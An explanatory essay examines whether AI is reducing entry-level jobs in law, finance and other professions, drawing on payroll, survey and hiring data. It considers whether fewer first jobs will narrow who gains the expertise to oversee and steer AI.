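# Automation of entry-level work, closed professions and who gains the expertise to steer AI

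## What is the argument, and what has to be true for it to hold?

Most lawyers, bankers, engineers and civil servants learn most of their trade after their formal education ends. At a law firm, new recruits review contracts and a partner corrects their work, until after some years they can do it without the partner. Entry-level work, meaning the jobs and tasks that employers give to people with little or no experience in an occupation, has therefore provided both income and training. Mohamed Abdel-Maguid, a pro vice-chancellor at Canterbury Christ Church University, lists its main tasks in *AI is raising the first rung* (2026), a post for the British higher-education think tank HEPI: routine analysis, first drafts, basic coding and standard research. He grants that this work was never exciting, but says it gave juniors feedback, supervised responsibility and room for small mistakes.

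They gained expertise, which the labour economist David Autor (2024) defines in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* as the knowledge or competency that a particular task requires. He adds that expertise earns extra pay only when it is both necessary and scarce. American air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make quick decisions to prevent collisions. In 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380, because a controller needs years of education and apprenticeship and a guard needs almost none.

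AI systems that write text and code on request can now do much of what beginners used to do. Several writers fear for the supply of experts as a result, and some of them fear for politics too. Put together, their worries make an argument in five steps:

1. AI removes entry-level work.
2. That work was how people trained, so fewer people become experts.
3. The places that remain go more often to the well connected and the well off.
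4. Steering AI, which means making or checking the decisions that shape how AI is built, tested, deployed and regulated, takes the expertise in question.
5. A narrow group therefore steers AI, and its rule is less legitimate, and perhaps worse, than rule by a wider group would be.

The argument is a composite, and all of its steps must hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, and treats the steps as independent, should give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance. The last two steps could be true even if the others are not. A few people at a few companies might have too much say over AI even if every law firm kept hiring as before.

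### From fewer first jobs to fewer experts

Researchers who study the removal of entry-level work usually start from AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or is being used for. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a May 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Exposure leads to fewer entry-level jobs only if employers respond by hiring fewer beginners rather than giving them different work. Abdel-Maguid thinks the jobs themselves are also changing, with employers asking new graduates for judgement and leadership from the start while cutting the routine work through which people used to develop those skills.

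The claim about training rests on tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. Autor quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." Beginners have acquired such knowledge through a training bargain, doing useful work for modest pay while their seniors teach them. *Training in the Age of AI* says that "juniors pay for training by doing menial tasks". The economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* why employers needed the bargain. A firm hesitates to pay to train someone a rival can then hire away, but a junior who brings in revenue while learning covers the cost before leaving.

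Writers who agree that AI threatens this bargain disagree about what employers were getting out of it. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026) that juniors' output was close to worthless, since partners had to check it and often redo it. In his view, firms paid for it anyway to turn juniors into partners, and whatever the juniors produced helped offset the cost. Nolan Lovett, a scholar of workplace training, takes nearly the opposite view in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026). He argues that firms hired juniors because they needed junior work done, and that the profession's next generation of experts was an unplanned side effect.

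If firms knowingly hired juniors as future partners, they still have a reason to hire them after AI takes over contract review, though at a higher net cost. But if the training was an accidental result of the work, it will end when firms no longer need juniors to do that work.

Lovett uses the economics of shared pastures to explain why firms would let this happen. He treats a profession's experts as a common pool that every firm draws on. A firm that cuts its junior posts keeps all the savings, but leaves slightly fewer experts for everyone who hires from the pool. The firm expects to recruit experienced people trained elsewhere, and for a long time it can. Lovett estimates that posts cut from 2023 onward would lead to a shortage of experienced workers only between about 2030 and 2045. He regards it as established that doing well with AI's help differs from being able to do the work unaided,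 but presents the shrinking of whole professions as a prediction that evidence could refute.

Training might get worse even if the number of entry-level jobs held steady, so job counts alone would not show whether people are still becoming experts of the same quality. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill. When machines take over more routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices for each piece of work, and the novices they release go to weaker experts. Output rises immediately and novice employment need not fall, but the next generation learns from weaker experts and has less skill to pass on. The result reverses if automation saves the best experts so much supervising time that they take on more novices in total.

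### Fewer experts, or experts from fewer kinds of home

The argument so far doesn't establish who loses out. Whether a profession shrinks is separate from whether it draws people from a narrower range of socio-economic backgrounds, meaning the class, income or education of the households they grew up in. For example, a hypothetical profession might admit 1,000 people a year, 200 of them from working-class homes.

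| | Places | Working-class share | Working-class entrants | Other entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Fewer places, same share | 600 | 20% | 120 | 480 |
| Same places, lower share | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 880 |
| Fewer places, lower share | 600 | 12% | 72 | 528 |

Suppose a profession has 1,000 places and 20 per cent go to working-class applicants. The number of working-class entrants would fall from 200 to 120 if the profession cut its places to 600, or if the working-class share fell to 12 per cent, so you can't tell from the count alone which happened. In the first case, every group loses 40 per cent of its entrants. In the second, other applicants gain the 80 places that working-class applicants lose. If both changes happen, the number falls to 72. Restoring all 1,000 places without changing how the profession selects people would then bring it back only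 to 120.

In the later steps, too, the total matters if a country needs a certain number of people able to check AI systems, while the share matters if the worry is that the people making decisions are too alike. A committee of 25 drawn at random from these entrants would have on average five working-class members at a 20 per cent share and three at 12 per cent, however many places there were.

The claim that the remaining places go to the privileged is therefore separate and needs its own mechanism. Sociologists speak of social closure when a group keeps advantages for itself by restricting who may join. The opposite is an open entry route, a way into a profession that does not depend on family money or connections. An advertised graduate job with a salary from the first day comes close to one. Connections can work quietly, through a tip about a vacancy, or openly, as in patronage, where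 a powerful person appoints people to office at their own discretion. Times Higher Education's *Graduates from deprived backgrounds 'earn less with same degree'* covers a report that offers several possible reasons for the pay gap. Disadvantaged graduates may lack professional contacts, the manner that comes from growing up in a professional household, or a family safety net that would let them take risks. These reasons are conjectures about pay among people who already have degrees, so they bear only indirectly on who gets a scarce first job.

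Money could matter more directly. In Ide's model, novices own nothing and cannot borrow against skills they do not yet have, so they can offer a good mentor only their labour, which AI makes less valuable. The model also assumes that novices all start out alike, so it cannot show who would win the places if some had rich parents. An employer whose trainees no longer cover their costs might charge them a fee or offer the place unpaid, and either way family money would decide who could accept. But an employer with far more applicants than places could instead use stricter and more impartial tests.

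### Expertise and the right to steer

Lovett gives the fullest argument that steering AI takes the kind of expertise AI may erode. He separates surface checking, which catches nonsense and bad formatting and can be learned by using AI, from substantive checking, which catches answers that look right but are wrong. For example, a financial analyst needs deep knowledge of markets to see that a mathematically correct risk assessment rests on a bad assumption. Lovett uses the term "Validation Tether" for the way good oversight depends on first-hand mastery. The argument assumes that AI will keep needing human checks. If AI became fully reliable on its own, he says, the problem would become one of displaced workers.

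Enforcing the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, depends on scarce technical specialists. Governments already struggle to recruit such people in general, and competition for them is fiercer in AI than in most fields, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that automating research would leave AI companies with far fewer human researchers, so that a handful of people would make decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks on them.

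But these are shortages of AI specialists, and the first steps of the argument concern lawyers, bankers and officials as much as programmers. A country could lose half its trainee property lawyers without losing anyone who can test a new model for dangerous abilities. For the step to hold, either the lost first jobs must include those that lead to technical work on AI, or "steering" must include the work of the lawyer who checks an AI system's legal advice and the official who decides whether a ministry should buy it. The broader meaning makes the step easier to defend, but it also gives each person a smaller share of the steering, which makes it less apt to call them a ruling group.

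The conclusion refers to a closed elite, a small influential group whose new members come mostly from the same families and institutions as the old ones. Its complaint about legitimacy could be descriptive or normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that legitimacy in the descriptive sense is a matter of what people believe about political authority. In the normative sense, it concerns whether authority is justified, where authority means a right to rule (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). The two senses can give different answers, because people may accept rulers who have no right to rule or reject rulers who have one.

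On the normative reading, experts' backgrounds may not matter at all. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) discusses the constitution Anthropic wrote to set out how its AI system Claude should reason and behave, and objects that "intellectual labor does not confer democratic authority". That objection would stand even if Anthropic's staff were a perfect cross-section of the public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies to AI the work of the political theorist Robert Dahl, who likewise held that democratic procedures have an authority that superior knowledge cannot replace. If legitimacy comes from public authorisation, opening up the professions does not supply it, and someone who holds step 5 has to explain what a wider mix of experts adds. The separate claim that a narrow group would also govern *worse* needs evidence that people from similar backgrounds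 miss things, or favour people like themselves, when they make decisions about AI.

### Pyramid replacement

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about what happens when AI can do most paid work, gives the starkest version of the argument. It pictures a large office-based firm as a pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom and a few executives at the top. Every year people at each level leave or are promoted, and the firm refills the bottom from universities. Then an AI system arrives that does a junior's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. The firm could ignore it, dismiss everyone, or hire fewer people. Drago and Laine expect most firms to hire fewer people, because that saves money without any dismissals.

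They call what follows "pyramid replacement", and it has six stages:

1. Firms hire fewer entry-level staff.
2. Entry-level hiring ends and hiring just above it shrinks.
3. The bottom layers disappear, perhaps when a recession gives managers an excuse for layoffs, and cuts reach management.
4. AI does almost all the work.
5. Only the top executives remain.
6. At a few firms the board replaces the executives too.

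An obvious objection is that a firm with no juniors today will have no managers in ten years. Drago's *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, an earlier version of the essay, replies that an observant firm will expect to need few managers by then either. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, cost, unions or sceptical managers could slow the process, and that some industries rely on prestige and personal relations, which will be harder for AI to replace. They call the final stage their most speculative.

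Social position then becomes fixed. Drago and Laine argue that talent is currently hard to buy, because talented people are rare, hard to identify and often not motivated by money. That gives able people without wealth a way up. Once owners of capital can buy any amount of machine talent, they no longer need these people, and those who start without capital cannot catch up. Drago and Laine imagine a future in which someone explains their power by saying "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". They make a partial exception for politics, because they guess that most people will want human politicians.

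Pyramid replacement also leads to a closed elite, but through a different mechanism from the five-step argument. In the five-step argument, human expertise stays scarce and valuable, and the few who have it gain power. In the later stages of pyramid replacement, human expertise is worth very little, and power comes from ownership. The two accounts agree only on the first stage or two, so evidence of a hiring freeze for juniors would fit either.

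### The opposite expectation

Autor expects, or at least hopes for, a different outcome. He argues that computers made information easy to get, which raised the value of the people who decide what to do with it, mostly graduates, while automating much of the clerical and factory work that had supported a middle class. AI could reverse this because it can support judgement as well as supply facts. Workers with a sound basic training could use its guidance to take on some of the decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers. Autor calls this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable", and he does not think AI makes training unnecessary, just as a nail gun helps a roofer but endangers a hobbyist. If he is right, more people will be able to do expert work and the professions will lose some of their monopoly. Even a sharp fall in traditional first jobs would then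 be a weaker guide to who can do the work, especially if beginners can also learn from AI some of what senior colleagues used to teach them.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) put both expectations into one framework. They argue that automation's effect on wages and employment depends on which of an occupation's tasks a machine takes over. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that could be computerised. For accounting clerks, software removed the simple tasks, such as filing and arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. The job became harder to enter, and wages rose by 39 per cent while employment fell by 32 per cent. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems removed the difficult tasks, such as tracking and pricing, and left counting and shelving. More people could do the job, and employment grew by 175 per cent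 while wages fell by 13 per cent. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018.

Applied to the professions, the framework implies that the pessimists are right if AI mainly takes over tasks that juniors do, and that Autor is right if it mainly takes over tasks that only seniors could do. The optimistic outcome also has a drawback, because skills that more people have tend to pay less. Whether a task counts as expert work also depends on the worker. Basic coding is simple work for a senior software engineer but expert work for a junior developer, so a tool that writes basic code can make the senior more valuable and the junior less so.

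## Is AI reducing the number of entry-level jobs?

Employers in the United States are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, relative to other work, and economists disagree about how much of the change is due to AI. The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who analyzed records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers. They published their first results in August 2025 and revised them in August 2026, with records through June 2026. They kept only full-time employees at firms that appear in every month since January 2021, which left between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. This sample overrepresents large firms and occupations with high AI exposure.

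Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly measured exposure to AI with ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task counts in full if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the task ratings into a score for each occupation and sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

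Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if employment there had grown as it did in the other three groups. The paper's headline figure of 19 per cent is the difference of 21 workers divided by 110. About half of that difference is a fall in employment, and the other half is the growth that exposed occupations would have had if they had kept pace. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

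The 19 per cent figure compares raw totals, whereas the same authors' earlier estimates of 13 and then 16 per cent declines came from a regression that compared more and less exposed young workers inside the same firm, after removing whatever affected the firm as a whole. The three figures therefore don't form a rising series. On the raw measure, the shortfall was already 15 per cent in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the following eleven months.

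The within-firm estimates have since become less secure. The new data match job titles to occupations better and include many titles that were previously missing. Under the original rules for which firms to include, they show a decline of about 5 per cent for the most exposed group, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and about 12 per cent for the second most exposed group.

None of this amounts to mass job loss. Employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Even among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by only 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses. These firms therefore have nearly as many entry-level jobs as before, if the term means jobs of any kind for people in their early twenties.

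The change has come through slower hiring rather than layoffs. Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed for every age group, and young workers' departures have slowed at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, whereas layoffs would have increased departures. Young people who already have these jobs are therefore keeping them, while those looking for one find fewer openings. Base pay has barely changed with exposure.

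The strongest hint that AI is involved comes from a second measure, Anthropic's index of what people use Claude for. It separates conversations in which the AI does a task for someone from those in which it helps the person do it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was 8 to 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in use where the AI does the task, and the effect weakened with age. Use where the AI helps the person had no clear effect on young workers.

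### How large is the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and they give several reasons not to read them as AI's effect.

Exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The pandemic gain had gone by November 2022, and the other 17 points or so of the fall took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. If the fall were only a correction after a boom, it should have stopped at that level.

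Education is harder to account for. Occupations with many graduates tend to be highly exposed to AI, and no occupation in the least exposed group has a graduate share above 35 per cent. Controlling for graduate share halves the difference between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. If the market for graduates worsened for a separate reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 is the better estimate. But generative AI is especially good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. The paper treats the two numbers as the ends of a range.

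The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, in employment growth from 2022 to 2024 between the most and least exposed groups of young workers.

| Sector | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
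| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources give similar results for offices but different results for schools, hospitals and government. The Census Bureau changed its survey weights to allow for immigration, which may explain part of the difference. Young workers may also be moving to firms outside the ADP sample. Either way, the 19 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole economy.

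### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores don't show which employers use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to fill that gap by comparing firms. The title adapts the term "skill-biased technological change", which economists use when a technology raises demand for educated workers relative to others, as computers did. Seniority-biased technological change lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones.

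Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn résumés and job adverts covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least once for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms qualified, under 4 per cent of the total but with about 16 per cent of the jobs. Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Six quarters later it was about 9 per cent lower at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment at adopters kept growing. Slower hiring explained the difference, as in the ADP data. Adopters also began to drop AI-exposed tasks from their adverts for junior posts but not senior ones, and senior tasks did not move down to juniors in return.

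The main difficulty with attributing the decline to AI is how quickly it began. Junior employment at firms that adopted AI started to fall in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when the available models could do little of a junior's job. Economists at SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, also find such an early decline surprising. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but could not test, that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, the decline may be temporary.

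*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that the Bank of Korea has also described South Korea's job market as a case of seniority-biased change. Employers find it hard to adjust wages, so the burden of the change falls on newcomers. The paper adds that it is still hard to establish that AI caused the fall in junior hiring.

Results from Denmark are very different. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024, including lawyers, financial advisers and software developers, and linked the answers to government records of hours and pay. Young people's employment had fallen in several of these occupations, much as in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. Given that about 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use,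 the largest effect consistent with the data would have cut young workers' share of employment by 0.14 percentage points, less than a quarter of the actual fall of about 0.6 points.

The two studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. Hiring a specialist to install AI is a bigger commitment than telling staff they may use a chatbot, and about 40 per cent of Danish workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work anyway. The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, came into wide use. Both studies would also count a firm as a non-adopter if it froze hiring because its managers had read about AI but had not adopted any.

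Humlum and Vestergaard did find one sign that AI is letting more people do expert work, as Autor hopes. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, usually a better-paid one. But they moved mostly into IT support and office work, which need no formal credentials, rather than licensed occupations such as accountancy and teaching.

### Interest rates, remote work and earlier slumps

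Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that hiring weakened too early for AI to be the main cause. They point instead to the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). When business slows, firms stop hiring and fewer people quit, which most hurts people who don't yet have a job. In June 2026, Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, similarly blamed a market in which firms neither hire nor fire much (Fortune, 2026). Swedish researchers writing in ProMarket used the seven months between their central bank's first rate rise and ChatGPT's release to separate the effects of the two, and found little evidence that ChatGPT had reduced job adverts.

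Interest rates cannot easily explain why the American gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, their estimate only moved from 17.9 points to 17.8. But this control relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to office jobs in 2022.

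Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they included both AI exposure and remote work in the analysis, the link between AI and the fall in junior hiring disappeared. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same analysis on the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted the fall and remote work added nothing to the prediction. The results may differ partly because one study identified juniors by job title and the other by age.

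The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, notes that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But he suggests that remote work prepared the way for AI by breaking junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could handle. If so, remote work and AI are stages of one process, and a regression meant to separate their effects will give unstable estimates.

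Young workers also lost ground in exposed industries in earlier slumps, before generative AI existed. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government employment records to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. For each age group, it calculates the change in employment in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracts the older group's figure from the younger group's. This gives a relative decline of about 16 per cent for young workers from 2022 to the end of 2025, compared with about 15 per cent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 per cent for that of 2008–09.

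A gap of this size therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. In the earlier slumps, however, exposed industries cut older workers as well as young ones. This time, employment of older workers in those industries rose slightly, though the estimate is imprecise. Seniority-biased change would produce that pattern, but an ordinary slump would not obviously do so.

### What would settle the cause

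The studies of adopters share a weakness, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, avoided this problem for one product, GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code with GitHub and reviewed their contracts on fixed schedules set before Copilot's launch for businesses in January 2023. A firm whose review came early could add Copilot with little extra effort, because its lawyers, security staff and buyers were already meeting. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

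Some firms adopted Copilot because of a review. The timing of a review has nothing to do with how many people a firm wants to hire, so a later difference in hiring probably comes from Copilot. These firms cut their technical hiring by about 29 per cent a quarter, mostly in junior coding jobs, but did not lay off more people. The review dates had no effect on hiring before Copilot existed, or on hiring of accountants afterwards.

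The same data give some support to the sceptics. Adopters had been hiring faster than other firms before Copilot, so simply comparing the two groups would have made AI's effect on hiring look better than it was. Monthly hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7 per cent of staff at the start of 2022 to 1.8 per cent at the end of 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 to a slump across the occupation. In software, at least, both AI and the general slowdown cut hiring.

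Their method doesn't show what happened to the people these firms didn't hire, who may have found work at smaller employers. An answer for the whole economy would need monthly records of every employer's workers by age and occupation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as the ideal. It would also need dated records of each firm's AI use, and something like the contract reviews that made some firms adopt AI earlier than others by accident. Meng and Chen add that employers would have to record whether they replaced people who left, because a total doesn't show whether a firm froze recruitment or just left vacancies unfilled. Denmark's linked records come closest, but Danish workplaces chose when to adopt AI.

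### Which young workers are missing

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, tested whether employment had changed most in the occupations where AI had gained the most ability. They had language models from three companies rate about 99,000 small pieces of work at each stage of AI's development, from the years before ChatGPT to the agents of 2026. Their employment data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey.

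Total employment in those occupations held up, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for each standard deviation of the increase in exposure, roughly the difference between an average office job and an average computing job. The estimate was only 3 to 5 per cent in data that ended in 2025. The researchers found no such pattern for 2017 to 2022. Controlling for how common remote work was in each occupation removed up to half of the estimated decline.

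Most of the fall came from office support and especially customer service, and it mainly affected young people without degrees. Technical occupations contributed little, even though AI advanced most there. This is compatible with the Copilot result, because Raymond and Dillon studied large firms, which cut quarterly hiring by less than 0.2 per cent of their workforce. Meanwhile, graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the exposed occupations.

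We can learn little about the supply of future experts from a fall in customer-service jobs, even if AI caused all of it. Law firms, banks and engineering companies recruit graduates as trainees, and few partners or chief engineers began in a call centre. Someone who can't find a customer-service job loses income and perhaps a start in working life, but that doesn't reduce the number of future lawyers. There are also so few trainee lawyers that their number could halve without much effect on the national job total.

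Exposure scores also make changes in the professions harder to detect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the remote-capable jobs with relatively low AI exposure, so their 19 per cent figure might not reflect a collapse in legal traineeships at all. Scoring a whole occupation also ignores the differences between a trainee's work and a partner's. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored 9.4 million American job adverts one by one and found that employers were rewriting jobs as well as cutting them. From the third quarter of 2023, about 52 per cent of the fall in the AI exposure of advertised jobs came from a shift towards other jobs, and about 39 per cent from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. A firm can therefore keep its junior posts but remove the tasks that juniors used to learn from.

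The payroll and survey data agree in professional, information and financial services, but even there the 21-point gap covers bank tellers and receptionists as well as trainee analysts. Separating these groups requires data on particular professions.

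## What is happening to the first jobs in law, finance, engineering and government?

Law firms, banks and accounting firms are hiring slightly fewer beginners than they did just after the pandemic. Software employers have cut further, and the sharpest fall has been in the American federal government, which froze hiring for political reasons. The best evidence is the number of beginners employers hire each year. Surveys can make the fall look much worse, because they can give a company that used to hire one trainee as much weight as one that hires a thousand. The research company Gartner, for example, found that nearly one in four organisations had stopped hiring for entry-level roles as AI took over the work (Robbie, 2026, *AI shutting the door on entry-level jobs, Gartner finds*).

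### Law

New lawyers at large American firms, called associates, review documents for lawsuits, do the first round of legal research and carry out due diligence, which means checking the contracts and records behind a deal. Firms bill clients by the hour for this work, and AI can now do a good part of it. The New York firm Paul, Weiss began testing Harvey, an AI system for lawyers, in 2023, and its lawyers now use such tools for everyday drafting and document analysis, according to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026). Barclay Blair, who leads AI innovation at the firm DLA Piper, told a conference panel that due diligence on some types of financial contract now takes as little as two hours. Thomson Reuters, which reported the remark, sells AI to lawyers and so has a reason to publicise it.

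The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), an association of careers staff at law schools and law firms, counts American law graduates' first jobs. Its report *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) found that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 people from that class. This was 7.5 per cent fewer than the year before, and the first fall since the class of 2014. But the class was also 7.0 per cent smaller, so in both years the largest firms hired about one in five of the graduates who found jobs. Ten months after graduation, 92.8 per cent of the class had work, the second-highest rate NALP has recorded.

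Large firms usually have more applicants than places, though, so a smaller graduating class doesn't force them to hire fewer people, but their summer programmes suggest that they chose to. Students typically spend the summer after their second year of law school at a firm, and 97 per cent of them receive a permanent offer, so the size of a summer class largely settles the intake a year later. The average office had ten of these students in 2022 and 2023, nine in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026). James Leipold notes in *NALP: Accelerating Recruiting Trends Amidst Market Slowdown* that the largest firms' 2025 summer classes were the smallest since 2012. Those students graduated in 2026, so Gray and Taylor expect that year's intake to be smaller again.

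The cuts may have stopped. Firms made almost exactly as many offers for summer 2026 as for summer 2025, and students accepted 52 per cent of them, up from 49 per cent. If the same offices answered NALP's survey in both years, the 2026 summer classes would be about 6 per cent larger than the 2025 ones. But the median office made only four offers, the lowest number on record.

A separate count, covering a different set of firms from NALP's, shows no fall in 2025. The 200 American firms with the highest revenue hired 7,489 new law graduates in 2022, 7,640 in 2023, 7,417 in 2024 and 7,426 in 2025, according to figures from the data company SurePoint in Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026). Artificial Lawyer finds it puzzling that hiring stayed flat while these firms' combined revenue grew by tens of billions of dollars. In 2025 they hired more associates from rival firms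 than from law schools. Hiring flattened before lawyers used AI widely, and Artificial Lawyer suggests some older reasons, namely that clients dislike paying for beginners and that experienced lawyers bring in higher fees and need less training. Firms were already drawing on the common pool of experts that Lovett describes without AI prompting them to.

Gray, who directs NALP, leaves open whether the fall is a correction after several extraordinary hiring years or the start of a structural change driven partly by generative AI. American law firms also cut graduate hiring in 2010, after the financial crisis, and again in 2015. A correction looks like the more likely main cause so far, because firms hired unusually heavily in 2021 and 2022, and their hiring levelled off before AI could have done much of the work. AI's effect will be hard to identify in the coming years because the class graduating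 in 2028 was the largest to enter law school in 13 years. If firms keep their intakes level, more graduates will miss out on these jobs, and many people will blame AI.

Some firms are also hiring people to build AI tools. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology posts at its new AI subsidiary in September 2026, and that Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins were among the other firms looking for technologists. Cooley's 14 posts are few compared with the 540 or so graduate places that the largest firms cut between them, although the article's title implies a swap. Lorie Almon, who chairs the firm Seyfarth, told Law.com that partners "don't just come out of the ether" and that her firm would always hire junior lawyers (Seyfarth's *Law.com Quotes Lorie Almon on AI's Emerging Impact on Associate Hiring* (2026)).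 Almon, who decides how many people her firm trains, shares Harker's view of why firms train them.

In England and Wales, most new lawyers become solicitors, who have traditionally trained through a two-year paid contract with a law firm. Legal Cheek, a news site for law students and young lawyers, compared the number of training contracts that 109 firms advertised in its 2026 and 2027 guides. The total fell from 2,593 to 2,549, or 1.7 per cent. Twenty-five firms raised their numbers, 24 cut them and 60 made no change. Actual intakes can be a little higher or lower than advertised.

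Cuts at a few large firms account for most of the fall. Linklaters went from 100 trainee places a year to 60, after Legal Cheek had found it steady at about 100 in earlier years. Freshfields went from 85 to 70 and Pinsent Masons from 68 to 54. Legal Cheek thinks the growth of solicitor apprenticeships, in which school leavers qualify over six years while working, largely explains these cuts. But Linklaters takes only about six apprentices a year and has cut 40 trainee places a year. Once the scheme is full, the firm will have roughly 40 apprentices at a time in place of about 80 trainees, because each training contract lasts two years. The rest of the cut must have another cause, and Legal Cheek mentions AI and the weak British economy.

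Other firms increased their training places, with Birketts going from 30 to 41, TLT from 27 to 37, and the American firm Gibson Dunn from 15 to 25 in London. Clifford Chance cited AI when it announced job cuts in 2025, according to Axios, but it still offers 100 training contracts. Barristers, who specialise in arguing cases in court, train through a year-long apprenticeship called pupillage. There were 602 pupils in December 2025, up from 589 a year earlier and the most on record, according to Legal Cheek's *Six in ten pupil barristers are women, new figures show* (2026).

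Entry-level hiring has also risen at some firms elsewhere and fallen at others. In 2025 the Irish firm Arthur Cox raised its trainee intake from 45 to 63 and Matheson from 47 to 56, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Snapshot of the Solicitors' Profession 2025*. MinterEllison was the first major Australian firm to say that AI was reducing its graduate hiring, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). A firm's own statement is better evidence of the cause than an outsider's guess, although managers may prefer to cite AI rather than weak demand.

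### Rules that protect a training period

Under the route that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) introduced in 2021, new solicitors in England and Wales must pass exams and complete two years of qualifying work experience, as the SRA's *Education and training* (2026) sets out. This requirement applies however much of the work AI does. But beginners have to find the experience themselves, because the rule doesn't require firms to offer places. If firms cut places, each lost place could mean one fewer solicitor.

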